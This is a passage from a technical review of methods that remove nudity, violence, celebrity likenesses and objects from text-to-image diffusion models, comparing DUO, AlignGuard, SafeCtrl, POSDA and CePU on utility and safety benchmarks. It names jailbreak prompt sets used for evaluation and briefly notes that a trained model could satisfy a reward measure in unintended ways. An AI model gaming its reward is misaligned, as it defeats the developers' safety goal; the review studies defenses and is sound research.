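Raising the error on the unsafe image also raises it on features the cyclist image shares with the unsafe one, while lowering the error on the safe image lowers it on features the cyclist image shares with the safe one. Suppose one direction in the weights handles daylight and another handles skin. The cyclist image uses both, with $g=(1,\,0.3)$, and the unsafe image has $b=(1,1)$. If the safe image has the same daylight, $a=(1,0)$, the daylight terms cancel and the error on the cyclist image rises by $0.3\eta$. If the safe image is an indoor scene with $a=(0.2,\,0)$, the error rises by $1.1\eta$. A badly matched pair therefore raises the error more on ordinary pictures, and even a perfectly matched pair raises it somewhat on pictures that share features with the unsafe content.

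This describes one picture and one step. Averaged over all ordinary pictures, the first steps should do very little damage, because the original training already brought the generator close to a minimum of its average error. Near a minimum, the damage grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so moving twice as far does about four times the damage. That may be part of the reason Park and colleagues found a sharp bend in DUO's trade-off curve, where the first gains in safety did little damage and later ones did much more.

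Evaluating the loss under the unsafe prompt only partly protects the model's behavior on ordinary prompts. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* evaluates both images under the unsafe prompt so that training targets the context in which the unsafe image appears. Training could in principle change the model's behavior only under such prompts, but the loss doesn't require this because it has no term for ordinary prompts.

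### Questions about the picture

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* measures utility with TIFA (text-to-image faithfulness evaluation with question answering), which has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions about what the images should contain. Two-thirds of the questions are yes-or-no and the rest are multiple choice. The generator makes one image per prompt, and Qwen-3-32B, a model that can read images, answers the questions. The score is the percentage of answers that agree with the prompt. For "three golden retrievers", the questions might cover whether there are dogs, their breed and how many there are. An image of two retrievers would fail the last question, but its CLIPScore might hardly change.

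The paper tested eight existing safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, seven of which appear below. None of the eight uses preference training.

| Method | Part it changes | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA | Relative change in TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | – |
| RECE | Denoising network | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | −2.0% |
| SLD | Sampling only | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | −3.1% |
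| DES | Text encoder | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | −6.2% |
| STEREO | Denoising network | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | −8.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | −17.3% |
| MACE | Denoising network | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | −18.0% |
| SafeCLIP | Text encoder | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 | −21.2% |

DES, which retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts toward safe ones, is the paper's main example. Its FID is better than the original model's, but its TIFA score is 6.2% lower. On questions about food, the TIFA score falls from 84.1 to 71.1. CLIPScore, computed separately for each category of question, stayed near 0.30 (out of a maximum of 1) for food and every other category.

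FID is clearly unreliable here. SLD has a worse FID than AdvUnlearn but answers 11 percentage points more of the questions correctly. CLIPScore does better than the paper's title suggests. It ranks all ten models, including the original and the paper's own method, in the same order as TIFA, apart from the tie between SLD and DES. But across these models, a one-point drop in CLIPScore goes with a drop of about four points in TIFA, so a loss that looks negligible in a table can mean that the model gets many more details wrong.

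### Is the text encoder to blame?

The paper traces the lost details to the text encoder, which maps each prompt to a point in a space where similar prompts lie close together. It measures the spread of the points (their average squared distance from their mean) before and after safety training, and how many of each prompt's five nearest neighbours stay the same. DES shrinks the spread to 0.80 of the original and AdvUnlearn to about 0.72. If "three dogs" and "two dogs" move closer together, the denoising network has less information about how many dogs to draw. Within DES, the question categories with the greatest shrinkage also had the largest drops in TIFA score.

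This can't be the whole explanation, because MACE changes the denoising network instead and still lost 18%. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion*, found similar losses when they tested 16 ways of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, again none of them preference-trained. They used two other benchmarks of whether a picture follows its prompt in detail, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval. ESD, which leaves the text encoder unchanged, barely changed FID (17.87 to 17.96) but lost 10.5% on T2I-CompBench++ and 11.1% on GenEval. Its score for putting the right colour on the right object fell by 27%.

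An eraser called ACE avoided these losses on both benchmarks, matching the original model while removing nudity for 99.5% of the 200 test prompts. But when Komaei Koma and colleagues rewrote the same prompts to leave out the nudity, changing "a naked man" to "a man", ACE's score for following them fell by 14.7%. A method can therefore do well on benchmark prompts about things like green bananas and brown dogs and still have trouble with ordinary pictures of people.

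Results on these benchmarks also depend on the setup. MACE loses 40.5% on GenEval in *The Illusion of High Utility* and 15.9% in *Erasure or Erosion*. The first paper leaves out GenEval's hardest categories, but results also differ on prompts with two objects, a category both papers include. MACE succeeds on these 8.8% of the time in one paper and 24.2% in the other, while the unedited model succeeds about 35% of the time in both. The researchers probably used different versions or settings of MACE.

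### How did the preference-trained models score?

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* lists AlignGuard among the methods whose developers measured utility only with FID and CLIPScore. The paper omits AlignGuard from its main comparison but gives TIFA scores for the Stable Diffusion 2.1 version in an appendix. The table shows eight of the 11 categories. SAGE, the paper's own method, adds two terms to DES to preserve the spread and neighbourhoods of the prompts.

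| Questions about | Unedited model | AlignGuard | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 72.3 | 66.9 | 68.5 |
| Materials | 87.6 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| Animals | 87.2 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| Attributes | 78.4 | 74.8 | 77.9 |
| Objects | 82.1 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Food | 85.8 | 83.5 | 79.3 |
| Colours | 82.2 | 80.8 | 77.6 |
| Counts | 69.7 | 70.8 | 67.8 |
| Average, all categories | 79.1 | 75.9 | 75.7 |

AlignGuard loses 3.2 percentage points, or 4.0% of the original score. With more than 25,000 questions, the loss is too large to attribute to chance, but it is modest, and the paper calls it small. SAGE, which was designed to protect this ability, loses slightly more on the same generator. SAGE lost only 0.9 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so its advantage didn't carry over well.

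AlignGuard does worse than SAGE on safety, still producing nudity in 36.5% of attempts against SAGE's 12.2%, averaged over four kinds of attack prompt and the sexual prompts from I2P. The comparison somewhat favours SAGE, because its training data covers only sexual content, whereas AlignGuard's covers seven categories of harm and these results measure only one. Still, AlignGuard may have kept most of its utility partly because it changed the model less than a stronger defense would.

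The largest drop, 5.4 points, is on activities, and AlignGuard's training may explain it. The first loss rewards the model for drawing dancers when the prompt describes a fight, and many such pairs change the activity. The model may have become slightly more likely to replace the activity in ordinary prompts too, despite the second loss. Training a version without the second loss and scoring it on TIFA would test this.

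Preference training doesn't have to make a model worse at following ordinary prompts. Fu and colleagues applied Diffusion-DPO to Ovis-U1, a generator with 3.6 billion parameters, using about 33,000 pairs chosen for ordinary quality rather than safety. The GenEval score fell from 0.89 to 0.88, and the score on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, rose from 83.72 to 83.78. With their modified version, which weakens the push away from the dispreferred image, the scores were 0.89 and 84.84. These results may not carry over to safety training, because both images in each of these pairs were attempts at the same request, whereas safety training trains the model to depart from the request and pushes it much harder away from the dispreferred image.

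Nobody seems to have published TIFA scores for DUO. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tested four DUO models with different settings, but used LPIPS to measure how far their images departed from the original model's. LPIPS can't replace TIFA because a model could redraw a scene completely and still get every detail of the prompt right, or keep the scene almost unchanged and lose one of the three dogs in the prompt.

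The evidence on structured utility for preference-trained safety models comes from only one method, AlignGuard, tested on one generator with one image per prompt. It shows that AlignGuard reduces structured utility in a way that FID doesn't detect, but it doesn't support applying the paper's larger figures, such as the 17% and 21% losses, to preference training in general.

### Confining the change to part of the picture

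If the damage comes from changing weights used to generate every image, one remedy is to leave them unchanged. *SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) freezes Stable Diffusion 2.1 and adds a separate module that finds unsafe regions during generation and changes only those.

The detector has a small set of learned vectors, each of which comes to represent an unsafe concept such as nudity. At each denoising step it compares the features of the unfinished image with these vectors, which gives a map $A_{\mathrm{cross}}$ of where the concept seems to be. It then combines this map with a second one, $A_{\mathrm{self}}$, which records how strongly the parts of the image relate to one another:

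$$M=\mathrm{vec}(A_{\mathrm{cross}})\cdot A_{\mathrm{self}}$$

The second map spreads a detection on one part of a body to the rest of it. Because the mask $M$ can flicker between steps, the module smooths it by adding 0.3 times the previous smoothed mask to 0.7 times the new one.

The part that suppresses the content has its own matrices for turning the prompt into keys and values, in parallel with the originals. Each cross-attention layer then has two outputs, the original $Z$ and a safer $Z'$, and the smoothed mask $\bar M$ blends them at every position:

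$$Z_{\mathrm{new}}=(1-\bar M)\odot Z+\bar M\odot Z'$$

If $Z$ is 0.5 and $Z'$ is −0.1 at some position, a mask value of 0.9 gives an output of $0.1\times0.5+0.9\times(-0.1)=-0.04$. If the mask value is 0, the output stays at 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues train the new matrices with Diffusion-DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe images. The preference labels apply to whole images, and the mask is used only during generation. They present this as a way to avoid annotating images pixel by pixel, which holds for the preference training but not for the detector, whose loss compares its masks with correct ones that someone has to supply. The detector needs few correct masks, since the accuracy tests used ten images per concept.

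The SafeCtrl paper compares its method with seven others, none of them preference-trained. The table shows the four with the fewest detections. Like SafeCtrl, Concept Replacer (CR) locates an unsafe region, but it replaces the concept there with a specified alternative.

| Method | NudeNet detections, I2P | FID, I2P | CLIPScore, I2P | FID, COCO | CLIPScore, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 586 | – | 31.65 | 14.87 | 31.53 |
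| UCE | 182 | 14.82 | 31.32 | 16.09 | 31.29 |
| ESD-u | 180 | 21.93 | 29.62 | 14.11 | 30.34 |
| CR | 126 | 17.88 | 30.68 | 15.15 | 30.67 |
| MACE | 111 | 33.43 | 23.64 | 13.42 | 29.41 |
| SafeCtrl | 55 | 12.14 | 31.54 | 15.18 | 31.30 |

SafeCtrl has by far the fewest detections, and the best FID and CLIPScore on I2P. But I2P consists of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, so its FID and CLIPScore results mainly reflect how much of the scene survives when the module intervenes. On COCO, which tests ordinary prompts, SafeCtrl does well but doesn't stand out. The paper claims that SafeCtrl's scores are consistently the closest to the original model's, but CR is slightly closer on FID, and a method called AC is closer on CLIPScore (31.37), although AC also raised the number of detections to 838. The paper doesn't report TIFA or any similar test.

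An ablation separates the preference training from the restriction on where it acts. It uses the same trained module with and without the mask.

| Version | NudeNet detections, I2P | FID, I2P | CLIPScore, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied to the whole image | 48 | 20.69 | 30.53 |
| Applied inside the mask | 55 | 12.14 | 31.54 |

The module removes more than 90% of the detections with or without the mask, so the mask isn't needed for removing nudity. Without the mask, the preference-trained module has an FID close to that of ESD-u, an ordinary eraser, so the benefit to utility comes from restricting where the change acts, not from the preference objective. It is unclear how much of the removal depends on that objective, because Zhang and colleagues don't report training the same matrices on safe images alone. The ablation also covers only I2P. On COCO the mask should be almost empty most of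 the time, which would leave the picture nearly unchanged whatever the module had learned.

The SafeCtrl paper argues that changing the whole model, as AlignGuard does, can affect the safe parts of an image. Its experiments don't include AlignGuard, so they don't test this comparison. The paper's claim that SafeCtrl leaves safe areas entirely untouched is too strong, because a change inside the mask can reach the background through self-attention in the next layer.

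The method depends on the detector's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested this on cars, horses and faces, because no large collection of unsafe images with correct masks exists. The detector's masks were poor early in generation and became reliable only in about the last 200 of 1,000 steps, when mostly fine detail remains to be generated. To put clothes on a figure, the module presumably has to act earlier, while the masks are still rough.

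Users could remove SafeCtrl's module from a publicly released generator, just as they can remove a filter. SafeCtrl therefore better suits a company that runs the generator on its own servers and cares a lot about not changing ordinary images.

### Rewarding the unlearning directly

*Preference-Calibrated Optimization with Score-Level Distribution Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Unlearning* (ICML 2026) proposes POSDA, which also edits the generator itself but changes what training rewards and how it protects the rest of the model.

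The POSDA paper argues that earlier methods optimize a substitute for unlearning. DUO's loss, for example, rewards a gap between errors on two training images, and its developers hope that a wide gap means the generator no longer draws nudity. POSDA constructs a reward that explicitly measures the unlearning goal and treats unlearning as preference optimization with that reward. This might let training stop changing the model once the unsafe content is gone. But the model could learn to satisfy the measure in an unintended way, so the reward has to be more reliable than a detector with known blind spots.

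The second change concerns the score function, the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable. (This is a different use of "score" from a benchmark result.) A diffusion model's noise prediction gives it directly:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\theta(x_t)\approx-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

Two models that predict nearly the same noise therefore have nearly the same score. The squared difference between their scores is

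$$\frac{\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert_2^2}{1-\alpha_t}.$$

At pure noise, where $\alpha_t$ is close to zero, this is DUO's output-preserving term. Constraining the score at other noise levels would also protect the stages at which objects, counts and colours take shape, and would weight errors more heavily as the picture gets cleaner. If the two predictions differ by 0.01 in some entry, the scores differ by 0.01 at pure noise and by 0.02 when $\alpha_t=0.75$.

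Such a constraint can't apply everywhere at full strength, because two models with the same score for every image at every noise level would generate the same pictures, including the unsafe ones. The constraint has to exclude unsafe content or let the reward override it there, and how POSDA decides where to do this matters more than the general form of the penalty. POSDA's stated aim is to preserve the structure of the model's image distribution and prevent it from drifting. The paper contrasts this with methods that limit changes to the weights or outputs, but since the score is a rescaled output, the difference must lie in where and how the constraint applies.

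The experiments cover the removal of objects, artistic styles and unsafe content. According to the abstract, the method achieves the best erasure to date and better utility than existing methods, but the abstract gives no figures and doesn't name those methods. It attributes the results to the two changes together. Two runs could separate their effects, one combining the new reward with DUO's pure-noise term and the other combining the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss with the score constraint. If the second run kept most of the gain in utility, the benefit would come from the constraint, as it does from the mask in SafeCtrl.

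## How well do the objectives carry over to newer and faster generators?

Most of the evidence on DUO and AlignGuard comes from versions of Stable Diffusion that use a convolutional network to build an image over dozens of denoising steps. Newer generators tend to use transformers, and developers often compress generators to run in only a few steps. DUO has been tested on a transformer in one small experiment. In a full study of compressed generators, researchers argue that the preference loss should measure a different kind of error.

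### DUO on Stable Diffusion 3

Park and colleagues also used DUO to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 3, whose mmDiT transformer processes the prompt and the image together. They didn't try removing violence from that model.

Stable Diffusion 3 learns by rectified flow, a form of flow matching. It mixes image and noise along a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and predicts the velocity $v=\epsilon-x_0$ instead of the noise. This should matter little to a preference loss, because a velocity prediction $\hat v$ implies a noise prediction $\hat\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)\hat v$, and so

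$$\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\rVert_2^2=(1-t)^2\,\lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2.$$

At any given noise level, a lower velocity error means a lower noise error, so the two errors differ only in how they weight the noise levels. The velocity error is 4 times the noise error at $t=0.5$ and 100 times at $t=0.9$, which is another reason not to copy a value of $\beta$ from one generator to another.

DUO normally leaves the cross-attention layers untrained, but an mmDiT has no separate ones because words and image regions attend to one another in the same layers. Park and colleagues don't explain which layers they trained, although the choice should affect how well the unlearning holds up under unfamiliar wording.

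They used the same five values of $\beta$ as before but kept the learning rate at $3\times10^{-5}$ throughout. The effect of $\beta$ is therefore easier to isolate here than in the Stable Diffusion 1.4 experiments, where the learning rate fell as $\beta$ rose. The evaluation followed the same protocol as before. Park and colleagues plot defense against preservation without giving the underlying figures, and conclude that DUO removes nudity effectively and keeps the ability to draw unrelated things. They do give FID scores on COCO captions:

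| Model | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, unedited | 21.83 |
| DUO, β = 500 | 21.26 |
| DUO, β = 250 | 20.49 |

Both edited models score slightly better than the original, but differences this small are weak evidence about picture quality. Park and colleagues claim only that fidelity is comparable.

The attack test was probably easier to pass than the one on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The protocol uses ready-made attack prompts, and the 200 from SneakyPrompt had been tuned on that older model. Stable Diffusion 3 encodes prompts with a different set of text encoders, so some of those prompts might fail even on the unedited model. The experiment shows that DUO can run on a flow-matching transformer without severely damaging it, but it gives much less evidence about how robust the result is.

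### What changes when a generator needs only four steps?

A few-step distilled model makes an image in about 2 to 8 steps instead of 50 to 100. Developers usually train it by distillation, in which a student model learns to jump most of the way to the result its teacher reaches gradually. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (October 2026), by Gaurav Patel and colleagues at Purdue University and Amazon, is the main study of preference-based unlearning on such models. They presented an earlier version at the ICLR 2026 conference.

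Patel and colleagues compared DreamShaper, a variant of Stable Diffusion, with its distilled version by measuring how far each intermediate prediction was from the final picture. The original model's predictions kept changing over many steps, while the distilled model's were close to the final picture almost immediately, which leaves later steps little chance to steer it away from unsafe content.

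Distilled models also retain their teacher models' ability to generate unsafe content. Patel and colleagues report that the distilled DreamShaper produced more nudity than the original, but distillation doesn't seem to increase nudity in general. When they distilled Stable Diffusion 1.5, NudeNet detected 290 exposed body parts in the images generated from I2P prompts, compared with 291 before distillation.

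### Noise error and image error

Diffusion-DPO judges how likely an image is by how well the model predicts the noise in it. This makes sense for an ordinary diffusion model because its noise prediction also determines its guess at the clean image:

$$F_\theta(x_t)=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Substituting $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$ cancels the clean image and leaves

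$$\lVert x_0-F_\theta(x_t)\rVert_2^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\rVert_2^2.$$

At a fixed noise level, the two errors differ only by a constant factor, so an update that lowers one lowers the other (Lemma 1 in the paper).

Latent consistency models (LCMs), one family of few-step generators, can break this link. An LCM's guess at the clean image mixes in some of its noisy input:

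$$f_\theta(x_t)=c_{\mathrm{skip}}(t)\,x_t+c_{\mathrm{out}}(t)\,F_\theta(x_t)$$

The coefficients $c_{\mathrm{skip}}$ and $c_{\mathrm{out}}$ depend on the noise level. At zero noise, $c_{\mathrm{skip}}$ is 1 and $c_{\mathrm{out}}$ is 0, so the model returns a clean image unchanged. Lemma 1 applies to $f_\theta$ only if $c_{\mathrm{skip}}=0$ and $c_{\mathrm{out}}=1$.

Suppose one entry of the clean image is 1, the noise is also 1, and $\alpha_t=0.64$. The noisy input is then $0.8+0.6=1.4$. A perfect noise prediction gives $F_\theta=1$, but with $c_{\mathrm{skip}}=0.1$ and $c_{\mathrm{out}}=0.9$ the model's output is $0.14+0.9=1.04$. To output the clean value of 1, the model would have to predict a noise of about 1.06. Between 1 and 1.06, any change in the predicted noise that reduces the noise error increases the image error. Patel and colleagues call this mismatch "dissonance" and consider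 it a reason DUO and AlignGuard work poorly on few-step models.

The algebra is correct, but the effect is probably tiny in practice. In the LCM scheduler of Diffusers, the software library that most people use to run these models, the default coefficient is

$$c_{\mathrm{skip}}(t)=\frac{0.25}{(10t)^2+0.25},$$

with $t$ counted from 0 to 1,000. By $t=20$ it has fallen to about 0.000006, and $c_{\mathrm{out}}$ is above 0.99999. With those settings Lemma 1 holds almost exactly at nearly every noise level. The paper itself says only that the required values "may not always be the case". If preference losses do struggle on these generators, most of the reason must lie elsewhere.

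### Why not score the final image?

The obvious fix would be to put the image error, $\lVert x_0-f_\theta(x_t)\rVert_2^2$, into the preference loss directly, which works for any choice of coefficients. Patel and colleagues argue that this misses the property that makes few-step generation possible. A consistency model learns to give the same answer from every point on a path from noise to image:

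$$f(x_t)=f(x_{t'})=x_0$$

Because the answers agree, the sampler can skip most of the path. The image error compares each answer with the target separately, so training on it doesn't preserve the agreement between answers at different noise levels. The evidence is a series of pictures from SD-Turbo, a few-step generator, at successive stages of training. Training with the noise error or the image error unlearned the target poorly, while training with the measure that Patel and colleagues propose removed it gradually and kept the pictures stable. They don't give scores for the image-error version, so it is hard to judge how badly it fails.

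### CePU scores the change between neighbouring steps

Their method, consistency-enforced preference-driven unlearning (CePU), measures how much the predicted image changes between two adjacent noise levels. Take noise levels $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_m=t$ and define the change at each step as

$$\delta_\theta(x_{t_j})=f_\theta(x_{t_j})-f_\theta(x_{t_{j-1}}).$$

At $t_0$ the prediction is the clean image itself, so all the changes add up to the total error:

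$$f_\theta(x_t)-x_0=\sum_{j=1}^m\delta_\theta(x_{t_j})$$

Keeping every change small keeps the total error small, so it pulls the prediction toward the image and makes neighbouring predictions agree.

The next step connects this to the log-ratio in the DPO loss. Patel and colleagues assume, as the derivation of Diffusion-DPO does, that each model's guess at the clean image is the centre of a Gaussian with a fixed spread $\sigma_t$. The log-ratio is then the difference between the two models' squared image errors, multiplied by $-1/(2\sigma_t^2)$. Writing each error as a sum of changes and expanding the square gives

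$$\ell=-\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\Big[\sum_j\Delta^C(x_{t_j})+2\sum_{j<k}\big(\langle\delta_{\theta,j},\delta_{\theta,k}\rangle-\langle\delta_{\mathrm{ref},j},\delta_{\mathrm{ref},k}\rangle\big)\Big],$$

$$\Delta^C(x_{t_j})=\lVert\delta_{\theta,j}\rVert_2^2-\lVert\delta_{\mathrm{ref},j}\rVert_2^2.$$

The first sum compares the two models one step at a time. The second multiplies changes at different steps together. CePU keeps the first sum and drops the second. It then moves the sum outside the logarithm with Jensen's inequality, as Diffusion-DPO does, so that each update needs only one pair of adjacent noise levels:

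$$L_{\mathrm{C\text{-}DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta^C(x^+)-\Delta^C(x^-)]\big)\big]$$

This is the Diffusion-DPO loss with the change between steps in place of the noise-prediction error. Suppose the reference model's squared change is 0.010 for both images, while the trained model's is 0.009 for the safe image and 0.018 for the unsafe one. Then $\Delta^C$ is −0.001 for the safe image and 0.008 for the unsafe one, and with $\beta=500$ the sigmoid's input is 4.5. The trained model is steadier between steps than the reference on the safe image and less steady on the unsafe one.

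In practice, the two noise levels are 20 apart on a scale of 1,000. Each training update adds the same noise sample to an image at both levels, so the predictions differ only because of the noise level. Training holds the prediction at the lower level fixed as a target and adjusts only the prediction at the higher level.

### The terms that CePU leaves out

Dropping the products between steps saves a lot of computation, since a path of 50 steps has 1,225 pairs of steps, and a single sampled transition can't estimate any of their products. But without those products, the score may not agree with the quantity it replaces. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a heuristic and isn't guaranteed to have the right sign or rank images in the right order.

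Their counterexample has two steps and represents the image as a single number. The trained model's changes are 1 and −1, which cancel, so its prediction matches the image exactly. The reference model's changes are 0 and 1, so its prediction misses by 1. With $\sigma_t^2=1$, the exact log-ratio is $+\tfrac12$, meaning that the image is more likely under the trained model. CePU's score depends only on the size of the changes, $1+1$ against $0+1$, and is $-\tfrac12$.

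This is the more worrying direction of error for unlearning, because if the image is the unsafe one, CePU would count it as suppressed while the model still predicts it perfectly from the noisier input. The bound that motivates the method is useful for the safe image, since it guarantees a small total error when the changes are small, but it doesn't guarantee a large error for the unsafe image when the changes are large.

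The score has the right sign whenever the omitted part is smaller than the part it keeps. Most training probably doesn't meet this condition, but the sign can still be correct without it. For example, if all 50 changes along a path have the same direction and size, the kept part is only a fiftieth of the total, but both parts rise and fall together, so the sign is correct. The paper doesn't measure how often the sign is correct during training, so the support for CePU comes from its experiments.

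### A retention term on safe images

CePU adds a second loss to protect the rest of the model:

$$L_{\mathrm{ret}}=\lVert f_\theta(x^+_{t_j},c^+)-f_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+_{t_{j-1}},c^+)\rVert_2^2,\qquad L_{\mathrm{CePU}}=L_{\mathrm{C\text{-}DPO}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{ret}}$$

For a safe image with its safe prompt $c^+$, the trained model's prediction must match the reference model's prediction at the next lower noise level. This requirement covers almost the whole range of noise levels and uses real content, whereas DUO's output-preserving term applies only to pure noise. A larger $\lambda$ preserves more and removes less. Patel and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$ for removing a person's likeness and $\lambda = 10$ for removing nudity, after comparing trade-off curves on those same two tasks.

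CePU differs from DUO in both the error it measures and the way it preserves the model. The experiments don't include ordinary Diffusion-DPO with CePU's retention term, so they don't separate the effects of these two changes. The retention term could account for much of the difference in their results. On SD-Turbo, adding DUO's simpler preservation term to plain Diffusion-DPO cut LPIPS on ordinary prompts from 0.157 to 0.084, although nudity detections then fell by 89% rather than 93%.

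### Removing a famous face

Patel and colleagues tested CePU on SD-Turbo and on two distilled versions of DreamShaper, V7 and V8. They trained every preference-based method on the same SDEdit pairs for 500 updates, using rank-32 adapters and leaving cross-attention unchanged. The AlignGuard baseline uses AlignGuard's losses but has a single target, so these experiments don't test adapter merging. PSO (pairwise sample optimization) is the only baseline designed for few-step models, but it wasn't designed for unlearning.

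For the identity task, the model was trained to forget either Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt on 64 image pairs in which the safe image shows an unnamed woman or man. A celebrity detector checked 64 new pictures of the target and 256 pictures of four other actors.

On DreamShaper V8, the original model produced a recognizable Jolie 61% of the time and recognizable images of the other actors 68% of the time. CePU, DUO and AlignGuard all reduced the rate for Jolie to 0%. The other actors stayed recognizable in 55% of images with CePU, 33% with AlignGuard and 26% with DUO.

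These results make CePU's advantage look larger than it is, because CePU ran at $\beta=1000$ and the other methods at $\beta=250$. At 250, CePU kept the other actors recognizable 32% of the time, no better than AlignGuard. Using the same $\beta$ for every method isn't quite fair either, since CePU measures a different quantity on a different scale. A fairer comparison uses each method's best setting out of 250, 500 and 1000. The scores below are the harmonic mean of how often the target is unrecognizable and how often the other actors are recognizable.

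| Generator and target | DUO | PSO | AlignGuard | CePU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8, Jolie | 64.6 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 71.0 |
| V8, Pitt | 63.4 | 64.2 | 63.5 | 73.9 |
| V7, Jolie | 53.2 | 50.1 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| V7, Pitt | 56.6 | 51.9 | 66.2 | 70.5 |

CePU still comes first each time, but its lead over AlignGuard for Jolie is about 2 points, which could easily be chance with samples this small. On V8, where CePU averages 71.0 for Jolie and AlignGuard 69.3, the AlignGuard model still drew her recognizably in 20% of pictures, while the CePU model never did. CePU's advantage is therefore much clearer if a developer needs complete removal.

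CePU also had the lowest LPIPS of the preference-based methods in three of the four main comparisons, and DUO's was slightly lower in the fourth. However, this test used prompts such as a portrait of "a woman", which the retention term trains on, so it doesn't show how well CePU preserves unrelated subjects.

### Removing nudity

The nudity test is more demanding. The pairs came from 800 prompts that describe a naked person in an everyday scene, each edited toward the same scene without the nudity. The researchers counted NudeNet detections in images generated from six sets of prompts, including I2P and prompts from Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt, MMA and P4D. They measured LPIPS on 1,000 harmless prompts from a general web dataset.

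On all three generators, CePU has a setting that beats DUO on both measures:

| Generator | DUO, β = 100: fall in detections | LPIPS | AlignGuard, β = 100: fall in detections | LPIPS | CePU: fall in detections | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper V8 | 90.4% | 0.054 | 93.0% | 0.101 | 92.8% (β = 1000) | 0.035 |
| DreamShaper V7 | 88.2% | 0.041 | 90.0% | 0.042 | 92.1% (β = 500) | 0.033 |
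| SD-Turbo | 88.8% | 0.084 | 98.2% | 0.137 | 99.3% (β = 500) | 0.079 |

CePU also beats AlignGuard on both measures on V7 and SD-Turbo. On V8, the two remove almost the same amount of unsafe content, but CePU changes ordinary pictures about a third as much. This is good evidence that CePU offers a better trade-off, regardless of which of its two changes is responsible.

The same table weakens the claim that the older preference losses fail on few-step models. At $\beta=100$, both DUO and AlignGuard removed at least 88% of the detections on every generator. They fail at larger $\beta$. At $\beta=1000$ on V8, detections fell by 2.6% with DUO, 3.0% with AlignGuard and 92.8% with CePU. DUO and AlignGuard may have failed partly because they did not train for long enough. Patel and colleagues divide the learning rate by ten between $\beta=100$ and $\beta=1000$ but keep the number of updates at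 500. CePU worked with the same schedule, so it is at least easier to tune.

One possible explanation is that CePU concentrates on the noise levels that matter most to a few-step sampler. By Lemma 1, an error in the predicted noise becomes a much larger error in the predicted image when the input is mostly noise. A four-step sampler determines the main features of the image at these high noise levels, and a measure based on the predicted image gives them more weight than one based on the predicted noise. The image-error version in the SD-Turbo pictures has a similar emphasis but apparently did badly, so this can't be the whole explanation unless that version was poorly tuned.

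CePU's success on SD-Turbo also complicates the theory behind it, because SD-Turbo's developers didn't train the model to be consistent between noise levels. Instead, it learned partly from a teacher model's evaluation of its images and partly from a network trained to distinguish them from real ones. Patel and colleagues take the result as a sign that CePU captures something general about few-step models, but don't identify what it is. On SD-Turbo, CePU kept a favourable trade-off for I2P prompts when the sampler used only one or two steps.

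Older methods could remove as much nudity, but they changed the images more. FADE, which tries to protect neighbouring concepts, cut nudity detections on V8 by 98% with an LPIPS of 0.41. On SD-Turbo, ESD-u cut them by 96% with an LPIPS of 0.48, and its images followed the prompts clearly less closely. UCE's images on SD-Turbo stayed closer to the original model's (LPIPS 0.08), but it cut detections by only 39%.

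All six prompt sets test what a user can generate with text prompts. The paper doesn't report results for an attack such as Concept Inversion, so CePU's results don't show that the visual features are gone.

### Removing objects, where no safe version exists

A dressed person is a natural counterpart to a naked one, but nothing in particular is the safe version of a church. For objects, Patel and colleagues therefore drop the preferred image from the loss, as negative preference optimization does, and keep the retention term on pictures of other objects:

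$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta^C(x^-)\big)\big]+\lambda L_{\mathrm{ret}}$$

They removed each of ten object classes in turn from DreamShaper V8 and adapted the other preference-based methods similarly. They then ran a classifier on 500 pictures per class.

| Method | Removed object recognized | Other objects recognized | LPIPS, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 62.2% | – |
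| Diffusion-DPO | 9.1% | 52.0% | 0.331 |
| DUO | 14.5% | 61.7% | 0.063 |
| AlignGuard | 17.5% | 59.4% | 0.236 |
| FADE | 0.1% | 59.3% | 0.121 |
| CePU | 0.0% | 60.9% | 0.090 |

After CePU, the generator never drew a recognizable example of the removed object, and after FADE it almost never did. DUO's average doesn't show how much its results varied by class. It removed seven classes almost completely, but golf balls and parachutes were still recognizable more than half the time, and churches were recognizable more often than before (32%, up from 18%). DUO changed the other objects less than CePU did, so its main problem here is incomplete removal.

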